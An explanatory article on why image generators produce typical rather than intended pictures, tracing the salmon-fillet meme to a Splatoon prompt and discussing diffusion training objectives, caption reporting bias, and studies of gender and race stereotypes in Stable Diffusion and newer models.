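# Why image generators return typical pictures instead of intended ones

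## The salmon pictures and how image generators work

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Such programs reached a wide public in 2022, and users were soon disappointed to get pictures that roughly fit their words but weren't what they had in mind. Often the result looks like the stock version of the subject, the one anybody would find first on the internet. A joke about salmon has become a common way to talk about the problem.

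The salmon joke usually circulates as a screenshot of a tweet. Four realistic pictures show pink salmon fillets floating in water instead of live fish, and the text reads "The AI prompt was salmon in the river. So majestic". In later versions, the mistake is attributed to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or to machine translation. The pictures also appeared in a review of the Shanghai Biennale.

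The text in the screenshot is wrong, at least for the one picture whose origin anyone has documented. *Salmon in the river* traces that origin. It is a post from ALGOFOLK, a research project on the jokes and stories that people make with and about algorithms, led by Gabriele de Seta according to the University of Bergen's *ALGOFOLK* page. The screenshot appeared on the humour site iFunny in October 2022, where two commenters doubted it. One found it suspicious that the prompt box was missing, and the other insisted that the real prompt had asked for a salmon fillet, but neither offered any evidence.

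Reverse image search led from there to a tweet posted two days earlier by a user called DeltyThe73rd, which included three of the four pictures and got about 273,000 likes. Delty said that someone else had sent the pictures, but didn't explicitly mention a prompt. In ALGOFOLK's reconstruction, this tweet introduced the idea that the pictures showed an attempt at salmon in a river. Within two days, somebody had turned that idea into a statement about what the prompt was.

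A Japanese user, favorite_Bonsai, replied to Delty with a link to their own earlier tweet, from late August 2022, which contained one of the pictures. favorite_Bonsai plays Splatoon, a video-game series, and wanted a picture of "Salmon Run", a game mode introduced in Splatoon 2 in 2017. The player typed the name in Japanese script, *sāmonran*, to a chatbot on the messaging app LINE that ran Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released only on 22 August. The chatbot returned a picture of a long strip of bright pink fillet on foaming water. The player found this funny and posted it, remarking that the AI had pretended to know everything.

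The player wanted a scene from a game, so even a perfect photograph of live salmon leaping up a waterfall would have been about as wrong as the picture of the fillet.

It is less clear how far this history applies to the other three pictures. ALGOFOLK concludes that none of the four came from "salmon in a river" or "salmon fillet", but the chat screenshot links only one picture to a prompt. Other Splatoon players replied to favorite_Bonsai with their own salmon runs or asked how to make them, so the rest plausibly have a similar origin.

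### The fish or the food

Whether the fillet counts as a mistake depends partly on the word *sāmon*, a loan from English. Japanese already had a word for salmon, *sake*. Andoh (2022), in *A Taste of Culture*, traces the split to a marketing campaign in the 1990s, when Norway had more farmed salmon than it could sell at home and hoped that the Japanese, who had historically cooked their salmon, would eat it raw. The campaign called the product *sāmon*, and shops now use that name for salmon to be eaten raw and *sake* for salmon to be cooked. According to Japan Up Close, a man named Olsen chose the name to distinguish Atlantic salmon from Pacific salmon, and nearly every sushi restaurant in Japan now uses it.

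Reference works also associate *sāmon* mainly with food. tkgje.jp's *サーモン*, a dictionary-style entry, defines the word as salmon "especially for sushi/sashimi", and all three example sentences are about meals. ConceptNet's *サーモン*, an entry in a database of how words relate, lists seven broader categories for the word. Five are kinds of food, including sushi, and two are fish. So in shops and restaurants, *sāmon* mainly means something to eat, but it can still mean the animal.

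That would change what the joke is about. If the model received a word that mostly goes with food, a fillet is a fair response, and the mix-up happened when English speakers retold the story with "salmon in the river", which clearly means live fish. The picture would then be quite a good example of a machine falling back on the usual picture for a word, rather than one lacking common sense. However, the model learned from pictures and their accompanying text, and none of these sources counts those, so a sushi menu is only indirect evidence of what the model saw.

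A bigger gap is that nobody has shown that the Japanese word reached the model, and the connotations of *sāmon* matter only if it did. Stable Diffusion learned mainly from English text. The Tokyo company rinna, which later built a Japanese version, explains in *Japanese Stable Diffusion* that users had to translate other languages into English first, although the company was surprised to find that untranslated prompts sometimes worked. Some chatbots translated prompts themselves. *Discordに投稿したらStable Diffusionで画像生成するプログラム* (2022), a programmer's write-up dated 26 August, describes a bot for the chat service Discord that first passed Japanese messages through the translation service DeepL, because its maker was tired of translating every prompt by hand. The practice therefore existed within about a week of the salmon picture, but it is unknown whether the LINE chatbot followed it.

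If the chatbot translated the prompt and the model received "salmon run", the fillet is harder to explain. In ordinary English that phrase means the migration of salmon upriver, which people photograph for the live fish, and it has no connection with sushi. If the Japanese characters went in untouched, they would have been broken into fragments, because Stable Diffusion's software has no units for whole words of this kind. rinna gives the example of a short phrase meaning "salaryman, oil painting", which the software split into 12 pieces, most of them meaningless on their own, while the company's own Japanese software needed five. The model would then have worked from fragments of a word and whatever Japanese text was in its mostly English training data. The foaming water is perhaps a weak hint of translation, since a sushi topping has no connection with water.

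### Chollet's reply

The day after Delty's tweet, the computer scientist François Chollet replied that image generators interpret prompts statistically, rather than too literally as the meme made it seem. He wrote that a prompt for "salmon in the river" returns "the visual most likely to be associated with that caption on the Internet", so anyone who wants an unusual picture has to write an unusual prompt. He added that the models have some common sense, the kind that can be extracted statistically from web data, but that this is only part of the common sense humans have.

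Taken literally, "salmon in the river" could mean fillets in the water, because fillets are salmon too. A statistical reading depends instead on what usually appears in pictures with those words attached, and people rarely photograph fillets in rivers. Chollet's account therefore predicts live fish for the prompt in the joke, and that seems to be what people got. ALGOFOLK notes that several people who replied to Delty posted their own results to show that models could tell live salmon from fillets.

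So the explanation fits the replies better than it fits the picture Chollet was explaining. It might still hold given the history he didn't have. If the prompt was a Japanese word that mostly accompanies food, fillets are the likely visual after all. Even then, a fillet riding on foam is hardly a common photograph in any language. It looks more like two common things put together, which "the most likely picture" doesn't obviously cover. Chollet's phrase also doesn't distinguish between a model that returns the single most likely picture every time and one that returns pictures roughly as often as they occur in the data. The second kind would produce occasional outliers without special prompting. His claim is the natural one to test because it includes both a source for the typical picture (the web data) and a remedy for the user (a stranger prompt), and either half could be wrong.

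The salmon picture shows that a Stable Diffusion chatbot, at least once, returned a fillet on water to someone who wanted a video game. It doesn't show how often that happened or why. The player may have generated one picture or thirty before sharing this one. More important, people share pictures because they are funny, so a bot that drew sensible fish nine times out of ten would look the same on social media as one that drew fillets every time.

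Some anecdotes about AI have spread without good evidence that they happened. *Four Theses on Algorithmic Folklore* (de Seta, 2026) retells a famous one, in which the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the photographs with tanks happened to be taken on cloudy days. Dozens of versions have circulated since at least 1992. The writer Gwern Branwen traced them to a speculative question someone asked at a conference in the early 1960s, and thinks it very unlikely that the events happened as told. Networks do pick up accidental patterns, but researchers know this from other evidence. The salmon story is better documented, since a screenshot of the original exchange exists, but it also needs other evidence to support a general claim about image generators.

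### From captioned pictures to a new picture

A text-to-image model learns from pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's came from the web, mainly from the English part of a public collection called LAION-5B. rinna trained its Japanese version on about 100 million captioned pictures, by its own estimate a twentieth of what Stable Diffusion had, which implies that Stable Diffusion had about two billion.

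The software has two main parts, a text encoder and a diffusion model. The text encoder converts words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP for this, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with text. The diffusion model makes the picture. During training, the software mixes random noise, like the grain on an untuned television, into a captioned picture, sometimes lightly and sometimes until nothing of the picture is visible. The diffusion model receives the noisy picture and the encoded caption and estimates the noise. The software compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Over a vast number of repetitions, the estimates become good. The caption helps, especially when there is a lot of noise. If only a pinkish smear remains, the word "sashimi" narrows down what could be underneath.

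To generate a picture, the software gives the model the user's prompt in place of the training caption and starts from pure noise. The model uses the prompt to estimate which part of the image is noise, and the software removes a little of it. These two steps repeat, typically a few dozen times, until a clear picture remains. (Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture to reduce computation.) The starting noise contains no hidden picture, so the result depends on the prompt, the links between words and pictures that the model learned in training, and the random noise itself. Different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so each result is one sample from the range of pictures that the model makes likely for those words.

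The only thing this procedure has from the user is the text of the prompt. The user's intent is what they want the picture to show, including whatever the prompt leaves unsaid. favorite_Bonsai wanted a scene from Splatoon 2, but the prompt gave just the name. A prompt is underspecified when several different pictures would satisfy it. Nearly every prompt is underspecified, and this usually does no harm, because someone who asks for salmon in a river probably doesn't mind which bank the photographer stands on. "Salmon run" is harder because it fits two quite different depictions, or kinds of picture that match the words. One shows fish on their way upstream, and the other shows a game. A friend of favorite_Bonsai would have known at once that the player meant the game.

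The typical picture could enter at more than one point in this process, and rinna's conversion of the model is a small example. The company first swapped in a Japanese text encoder and trained only that, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. The Japanese word for "salaryman" now produced a businessman, so the encoder had apparently interpreted the word correctly, but the man had a Western face. He looked Japanese only after rinna trained both parts together on Japanese pictures. These are example pictures, not counts, and the second round changed both parts at once, so it can't isolate the cause. Still, the first round shows that a model can interpret a word correctly and draw a version typical of another culture.

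It is still unclear which stage produces the typical picture. Chollet attributes it to the web data, but the captions, the training objective or the text encoder could also be responsible. In commercial systems, so could guidance (which exaggerates the prompt's effect while the picture forms), further training on people's ratings, or software that rewrites prompts to recover what the user meant. It is also unclear what kind of failure this is. A system may return fillets because its builders optimised it for something other than what users want, in which case a better target could fix it. Or any model trained to give high probability to the pictures that accompany each caption may tend to produce typical pictures, however carefully its builders train it.

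## What the training objective rewards

In likelihood training, engineers adjust a model so that it gives high probability to the training pictures, given their captions. A model with the lowest possible training loss would draw each kind of picture as often as that kind occurs with the caption, rather than always drawing the single most probable picture.

An invented example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that among training pictures with captions like "salmon in the river", 60% show fillets and 40% show live fish, while every user who types those words wants live fish. (Real fillets are surely much rarer under that caption. An unwanted majority just makes it easier to see when the data and the users pull apart.)

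### Scoring a forecast

We can start with a hypothetical model that forecasts which depiction comes next but draws nothing. For each training picture, the software looks up the probability that the model assigned to the picture's depiction and records the negative natural logarithm of that probability. This is the log loss, measured in nats. If the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to the depiction that turns up, the loss is 0.105 nats. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.303 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

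A model that forecasts a 90% chance of fillets therefore has a loss of 0.105 on six pictures out of ten and 2.303 on the other four, for an average of 0.984. The average losses for other forecasts are listed below.

| Forecast (fillets / live fish) | Average log loss | Excess over the best forecast | Users who would get live fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.673 | 0 | 40% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 50% |
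| 90 / 10 | 0.984 | 0.311 | 10% |
| 10 / 90 | 1.424 | 0.751 | 90% |
| 100 / 0 | infinite | infinite | 0% |
| 0 / 100 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The loss is lowest when the model predicts the true mix of training pictures. Raising the majority's predicted share from 60% to 90% adds about fifteen times as much loss as guessing 50/50, so the objective discourages exaggerating the common depiction. The loss doesn't measure what users want, so it also penalizes the model they would like best. A model that always drew live fish would satisfy everybody, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to 60% of the training pictures.

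### Why the data's own mix is the best answer

The same result holds for whole pictures, where the possibilities are far too many to list. Write x for a picture and c for a caption. The data have a conditional distribution p(x | c), which is how probability spreads over pictures once the caption is fixed, and the model has its own version, q(x | c). The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

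KL = average of [log p(x | c) − log q(x | c)], over pictures from the data

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, split this average into two parts. Minus the average of log q(x | c) is the log loss from the table. Minus the average of log p(x | c) is the entropy of the data, or how unpredictable the pictures are even for someone who knows the true distribution. So

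KL = log loss − entropy

In the salmon example, the entropy is 0.673 nats, and the "excess" column in the table is the KL divergence. The entropy depends only on the data, so changing the model does not affect it. Lowering the log loss therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, and the model with the highest likelihood also has the smallest divergence from the data.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution q matches the data distribution p. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = q/p and averaging over the data shows that the average of log(q/p) is at most the average of q/p, minus 1. The average of q/p is at most 1 because the model's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of log(q/p), which is minus the KL, is at most zero. Lai and colleagues work without captions, but the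 same argument applies to each caption separately, so the ideal model reproduces p(image | caption).

Likelihood training uses the KL averaged over pictures from the data, which is infinite if the model omits any depiction the data contain. Lai and colleagues call this effect mode covering. If the KL were averaged over the model's own pictures instead, it would be just 0.511 nats for a model that draws only fillets. That objective would penalize a model far less for dropping the minority depiction.

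### From log loss to removing noise

A diffusion model never computes q(x | c) during training. For pictures that would mean adding up a quantity over every possible image. Its training reduces the error in its noise estimates instead, a method that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made practical. They mix a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε in these proportions:

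xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises, in 1,000 steps in their experiments. The loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the model's estimate:

loss = average of ‖ε − estimate(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Ho and colleagues derived this objective from a standard upper bound on the log loss, or negative log-likelihood. The bound splits into one term per noise level, and each term is a weighted squared error in the noise estimate. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) shows that, with suitable weights, the sum of the denoising errors over all noise levels is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's.

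Ho and colleagues dropped the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, training on the weighted bound gave a slightly better likelihood (at most 3.70 bits per colour value, against 3.75) but much worse pictures. The FID score, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones (lower is better), was 13.51 with the weights and 3.17 without them. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) describes the simplified loss as a reweighted form of the likelihood bound. Real diffusion models therefore aren't pure likelihood models. The weights would make no difference to a perfectly flexible network, since the estimate that minimises the error at one noise level is the same whether that error counts double or half. They matter in practice because real networks make errors, and the weights influence the noise levels at which those errors occur.

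The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a hidden number is 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, guessing 10 gives an expected squared error of 40 and guessing 0 gives 60. Guessing the mean, 6, gives 24, the lowest possible. So an ideal denoiser returns the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced this noisy picture under this caption, each weighted by its probability. Subtracting that average noise gives the average of all the clean pictures that could be underneath, which statisticians call a conditional average.

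A conditional average is a poor picture on its own. Pure noise as input doesn't rule out any image, so the ideal estimate for "salmon in the river" is a blend of every fillet and every fish, weighted 60/40, which doesn't look like a photograph.

### How averages become one sharp picture

Sampling avoids the blend because each step moves only a small part of the way toward the estimate. *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) describes the usual version of the loop, in which the software also adds a little fresh noise before the next estimate. Ho and colleagues explain that the steps must be small so that the possible slightly cleaner pictures nearly follow a bell curve, which the software can sample from by adding random noise to an average.

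A toy example with one number per picture shows how the choice happens. Every fillet picture is +1 and every live-fish picture is −1, and 60% of the pictures show fillets. At the start, the noisy value carries no information, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, which matches neither kind of picture. Later, the value consists of 0.6 of the picture plus 0.8 of the noise. The probability of a fillet is then 79% if the value is +0.5 and 37% if it is −0.5. Near the end, with 0.9 of the picture and about 0.44 of the noise, the same two values give probabilities of 99% and 1%, so the average is almost entirely over one depiction. In a real picture, the same narrowing continues through pose, lighting and ripples until the remaining candidates are nearly identical, so their average is sharp.

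Random noise determines which kind of picture the model draws, but each kind comes up in the right proportion. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the loop without fresh noise, in which the starting noise determines the result. In the toy example, the paths of different starting values can't cross, so every start above about −0.25 ends as a fillet and every start below it ends as a fish. A standard bell curve has 60% of its probability above −0.25, so an ideal model would draw fillets 60% of the time. More generally, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the exact procedure turns pure noise into the conditional distribution of the data, whatever its shape.

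The toy example also suggests at what noise level a model learns the 60/40 ratio. Once the noise is low, a denoiser's estimate for a noisy picture of a fillet depends only on what fillets look like, not on how many fish pictures exist elsewhere. Guth and colleagues make the general point that the relative weight of two separate clusters of pictures has no effect on a denoiser's estimate at very low noise, and that the model learns this weight at the noise level where the clusters merge. The choice between fish and fillet therefore depends on how accurate the model is while the picture is still very noisy.

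### Three meanings of "typical"

"Image generators return typical pictures" can mean three things, and the objective treats them very differently.

A typical picture can be a representative sample, one you might well get by drawing at random from the pictures with that caption. In the invented data, a live fish and a fillet are both typical in this sense, and the ideal model produces both. "Typical" can also mean the most common depiction. Only the fillet is typical in this sense, and a model that always returned it would have an infinite loss. Finally, "typical" can mean the individual image to which the model assigns the highest probability density, q(x | c). This is literally "the most likely picture", and it looks like neither a normal fillet nor a normal fish.

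Density measures probability per unit of space, and some kinds of pictures take up far more of the space of possible images than others. A photograph of a foaming river has countless variants with slightly different bubbles, and the probability of "foaming river" is spread across all of them. A plain grey rectangle has hardly any variants, so grey rectangles can be very rare as a group while each one has a higher density than any photograph of a river.

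If a picture has 1,000 independent details, each plain with probability 0.6 and busy with probability 0.4, the single most probable picture has 1,000 plain details. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular picture with 600 plain and 400 busy details. Yet nobody would ever see it, because there are more than 10²⁹⁰ pictures with the 600/400 mix, and practically every draw is close to that mix. Information theorists call the pictures close to this mix the typical set, which contains nearly all the probability but not the most probable picture.

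### What the densest pictures look like

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the highest-density pictures in real diffusion models. They sampled as usual down to a chosen noise level, then kept the usual pull towards higher density but stopped adding fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, they compared the results with 512 ordinary samples at several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

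On larger pictures, the researchers got blank images when they switched methods at a high noise level, cartoon-like drawings at moderate levels, and blurred photographs at low levels. This happened with models of faces and of churches, although the researchers say the training data contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved much the same way, even with "A photo of" in front of every prompt.

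These images seem to share a lack of detail. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces, and the likelihood the model assigned them always rose, more so with stronger blur. Across 1,344 such images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the picture contained, measured by compressed file size. That figure probably overstates the relationship, since the set consisted of photographs at seven levels of blur, and blur affects both measures. The method is also guaranteed to find the true peak only for data shaped like a bell curve, and the exact version would require about 400,000 times as much computation per step as normal for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. But the argument here doesn't depend on finding the exact peak, because pictures with far higher likelihood than ordinary samples do exist, they look wrong, and ordinary sampling in practice never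 returns them.

The typical set is only a rough guide to photographs. In the example of 1,000 independent details, nearly all outcomes have almost the same probability. But the details of real pictures aren't independent (a clear sky makes thousands of pixels plain at once), so no narrow band of probabilities contains all normal photographs. Guth and colleagues estimated the log probabilities of 64-by-64-pixel photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, and found a broad range. Sparse images had the highest log probabilities and densely textured ones the lowest. This still fits the general pattern that high density goes with plainness and has little to do with how common a subject is.

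### How much of the popular explanation survives

Chollet argued that a prompt returns the image most likely to accompany those words on the internet. He was right about the internet's role. An ideal model takes its proportions entirely from captioned data, and the loss does not push it to correct them. If fillets dominate the pictures for a caption, they will also dominate the output. In the invented example, users who wanted live fish will be disappointed 60% of the time.

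The claim that generators return the "most likely" picture is harder to defend. If that means the picture with the highest density, they would return blanks and cartoons. If it means the most common depiction, they would return fillets every time, which the objective penalises heavily. With training data that is 60% fillets and 40% live fish, an ideal model asked for four pictures would return four fillets only 13% of the time. The other 87% of users would see at least one live fish and could pick it. If a generator trained on that data nearly always returned fillets, something else would have to cause the extra uniformity. Possible causes include guidance, which departs from the exact procedure, and training on people's ratings. The captions and the way the words are interpreted could also be responsible, by giving the model a lopsided mix to begin with.

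Under this objective, an ideal model would sometimes produce an unusual picture from an ordinary prompt, so a user could get one by generating enough images. A depiction that makes up 5% of the data for a caption would appear about once in twenty tries.

### Finite data and imperfect training

All of this concerns a perfect model of an unlimited supply of pictures, and real training differs in ways that could disturb the proportions.

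Reaching the ideal would be undesirable with finite data, because the model would only reproduce its training set. Training can only average the loss over the available pictures, so a perfectly flexible denoiser would return weighted averages of them, and as the noise shrank the weight would settle on a single picture. Networks can avoid this because their structure favours smoother solutions. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping parts of ImageNet, and the two gave nearly identical probabilities to the same images. That is good evidence that such models learn something about pictures in general. However, their networks used no captions, so the result doesn't establish that a model gets the proportions right for any particular caption.

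The loss contains only a faint signal about the ratio of fish to fillets. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and at 3.75 bits each, encoding it takes about 11,500 bits. If the true share of fillets is 60% and the model draws 90%, this adds an average of 0.311 nats, or 0.45 bits, per picture, about one part in 25,000. Ho and colleagues found that most of the bits describe details too fine for people to see. A model could therefore have an excellent likelihood and a badly wrong ratio. Their simplified loss may help a little, since it puts relatively less weight on the lowest noise levels and more on the noisy pictures where the ratio is learnable.

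None of this explains why an error should favour the majority. If anything, a model too crude to keep two depictions apart would favour something between them. A single bell curve fitted to the toy data by maximum likelihood peaks at 0.2, between the fillets and the fish, where there are no pictures. The curve has to cover both groups, so it also covers the gap. A real network is far more flexible, but the same pressure might produce an occasional hybrid, such as a fillet riding on river foam. That is a guess, and nobody appears to have tested it on the salmon picture.

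The model also has trouble learning the right ratio when few pictures share a caption. Ten pictures drawn at random from a mix of 60% fillets and 40% live fish will contain more live fish than fillets about one time in six, and many captions on the web accompany only one picture. For those captions, the model can't learn a ratio from exact matches, so it generalizes from captions that the text encoder represents in a similar way. The share of fillets it learns for "salmon in the river" therefore depends partly on whether those similar captions come from anglers or fishmongers.

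## How web captions differ from requests

An angler who captions a photograph of a salmon is writing for people who can already see it, while someone who types "salmon" into an image generator is asking for a picture that doesn't exist yet. Both may use the same words, but the model has learned only from captions, so it treats the request like another caption.

*The Infinite Index* (Deckers, Fröbe and colleagues, 2023) compares a text-to-image model to the index of a search engine, with the prompt as the query. The model makes new pictures instead of finding existing ones, so it always returns something, however badly the query fits its data. Search engines suggest better queries and expand the ones people type, yet more than half of searchers still reword at least one query. Image generators at the time offered no such help, so people changed their prompts by hand until they liked the result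 or gave up. The training pairs don't record this process, because they link pictures to descriptions rather than to requests that the pictures satisfied.

### Who puts the pictures online

People publish pictures on the web for a reason. A fishmonger photographs fillets to sell them, a recipe site shows the finished dish, and a stock library keeps pictures it expects customers to license. According to Deckers and colleagues, the training pictures for DALL-E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion came from web crawls, and those for DALL-E 2 came from a crawl plus licensed pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists only "publicly available and licensed sources" for DALL-E 3.

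The captions that researchers quote give some idea of who publishes pictures on the web. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a picture of a bathtub captioned "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) quotes captions for "president" that name the heads of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and India's cricket board. Nobody chose these pictures to represent bathtubs or presidents in general.

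The 60/40 split between fillets and live fish is invented, but the real split can be measured because LAION is public. Anyone could sample the pictures whose captions contain "salmon" and sort them by what they show. Seshadri and colleagues did this for occupations.

A model that fit its training data perfectly would copy the proportions of pictures that publishers created. Berns, Colton and Guckelsberger (2023), in *Towards Mode Balancing of Generative Models via Diversity Weights*, object to treating the dataset as ground truth, partly because rare kinds of picture then come out less often and look worse. They propose weighting the training pictures so that each kind is equally likely, and tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. For salmon, the method would aim for equal numbers of fillets and live fish, whatever the proportions on the web. The results might be more varied, but an equal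 split is no better a guide to what a particular user wants than the web's split.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found a strong regional default in Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 pictures of each of several household objects from a plain prompt, and more from prompts that added North America, Asia or Africa. They then used CLIP to measure which continent's pictures each picture from the plain prompt most resembled. North America was the closest match for 99% of front doors, 96% of kitchens and every backyard, although most of the world's front doors and kitchens are elsewhere. The test probably overstates how North American the default is, because it had no European option, so a door in Leeds would likely have counted as North American, and because the pictures for "Africa" were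 caricatures of poverty that few ordinary doors anywhere would resemble.

### What people leave out of captions

Even if the pictures were a fair sample of the world, people would still omit from the captions whatever they expect readers to know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 0.7 million. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 of the former and over 100,000 of the latter in 2006.

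Gordon and Van Durme's explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow, because they take yellow to be the normal colour. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also report what they care about even when it is unsurprising, skip unusual facts that are trivial, and vary in all this by genre. Language models seem to overcome part of the distortion. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that such models estimate common but unspoken facts better than raw counts do, but overestimate very rare ones.

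Captions have a different effect from text alone because the picture still shows whatever the caption omits. A text corpus may hardly ever state that pencils are yellow. In a captioned collection, yellow pencils appear under the plain word "pencil", while many blue ones appear under "blue pencil". The pictures captioned just "pencil" are therefore more uniform than the collection as a whole. A model that learned the captions perfectly would reproduce that uniformity for anyone who typed just "pencil", even if the collection had plenty of blue pencils.

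Many web captions also describe their pictures poorly. Betker and colleagues note that people describe the main subject and leave out details such as a kitchen sink, the number of objects, their colours and positions, and any writing in the picture. Some captions say almost nothing about the picture, such as "is he finished...just about!" for a photograph of a quilt on an ironing board, or a string of numbers for a jar of rhubarb. A model learns little about quilts or rhubarb from such pairs, and a user who asks for three spoons to the left of a bowl is using words that captions rarely connect to anything visible.

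### How much of the bias comes from the wording

Occupations are a good test case because people often state gender in captions and software can classify it, at least roughly. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion exaggerated the gender imbalances in its training data. They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", none of which mentioned gender. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation and prompt. For comparison, they randomly selected 500 training pictures per occupation from those in LAION whose captions contained the occupation's name. They used CLIP to classify the faces as male or female and kept only pictures with a single face and a confident classification.

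They measured amplification as how much further the generated pictures were from an even split than the training pictures. In the example that opens their paper, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers, which is 25 points from even, and in 10% of the generated ones, which is 40 points from even. The model therefore seems to amplify the imbalance by 15 points.

But only some of those training captions resemble the prompt in leaving out gender. Women are 40% of the engineers whose captions state a gender but only 10% of those whose captions don't, which is the same share the model draws. As Gordon and Van Durme's account predicts, people stated gender more often when it was unexpected. For mechanics, captions stated gender in 68% of the pictures of women and 30% of the pictures of men. If women made up 20% of all the mechanics, those rates alone would reduce their share to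 about 10% among the captions that leave gender out.

Across all 62 occupations, 59.5% of captions stated gender. The researchers repeated the comparison with captions progressively closer to the prompts, excluding occupations where the data and the model leaned toward opposite genders. The averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are below.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
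|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Worded like the prompt and not stating gender | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the captions to the prompts therefore removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. Most of what looked like exaggeration by the model was already in the pictures with short, unmarked captions. The 0.68 is less informative because prompts copied from captions often state the gender, and the model then drew that gender 98% of the time. The figure was 2.05 for copied captions that didn't state gender.

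Some amplification remains unexplained, and the amount depends on the prompt. The matched comparison left 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues also couldn't isolate the text encoder's contribution, because the data OpenAI used to train CLIP isn't public.

Wording also affects which meaning of a word the generator depicts. Although the training captions for "president" cover charities, sports teams and companies, the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced heads of state, often American ones. When the researchers looked for captions worded like that prompt, they found official portraits of Donald Trump, George H. W. Bush and Ronald Reagan. People who write "portrait of President" are usually captioning a politician. Similarly, a portrait of an attorney usually showed a man, while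 an image of an attorney "at work" more often showed a woman. So for salmon, the ratio of fillets to fish among captions phrased like the user's request may matter more than the overall ratio.

### Stereotypes in old and new models

Bianchi and colleagues came closer to measuring the imbalance users see, whether the model or its captions caused it. They generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion and compared them with US labour statistics instead of the training data. CLIP classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. Every generated housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was a woman.

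The gap between 56% and 99% reflects a mix of who gets photographed, who publishes the photographs, what the captions say, and what the model does with them. It also depends on a crude classifier, which assigned each face to whichever of three racial categories it resembled most. Seshadri and colleagues can separate some of these factors because they had the training data. Their result doesn't make the pictures any more representative, because a model can follow its captions closely and still draw a tenth of its engineers as women.

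Both studies tested models from 2022, but later versions of Stable Diffusion didn't improve steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions. Men made up 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and, in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 70.1%. Women are 48% of scientists in US statistics, but they made up no more than 18% in any version's pictures of scientists.

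Men were also the majority, at 57.6%, across the ten occupations in the study that have historically skewed female. Reporting bias doesn't predict this. If most photographed hair stylists are women, the plain words "hair stylist" should appear mostly with pictures of women, and people would mention gender mainly when the stylist is a man. Something else presumably favours men here, unless the software misclassified the faces. One of the researchers checked 50 of the pictures by eye and agreed with the software on 48. The researchers also used guidance at a strength of 7.5 throughout, so the captions aren't the only influence on these numbers.

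Newer commercial models still have strong defaults, but these can differ between models. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times per prompt with each model. Software classified 96.4% of the 3,200 faces as white, but 93.7% of Gemini's pictures showed women, while 70.6% of GPT's showed men. GPT's results also depended heavily on which near-synonym the prompt used. "A human being" produced a man 99% of the time, while "someone" produced a woman 72.5% of the time.

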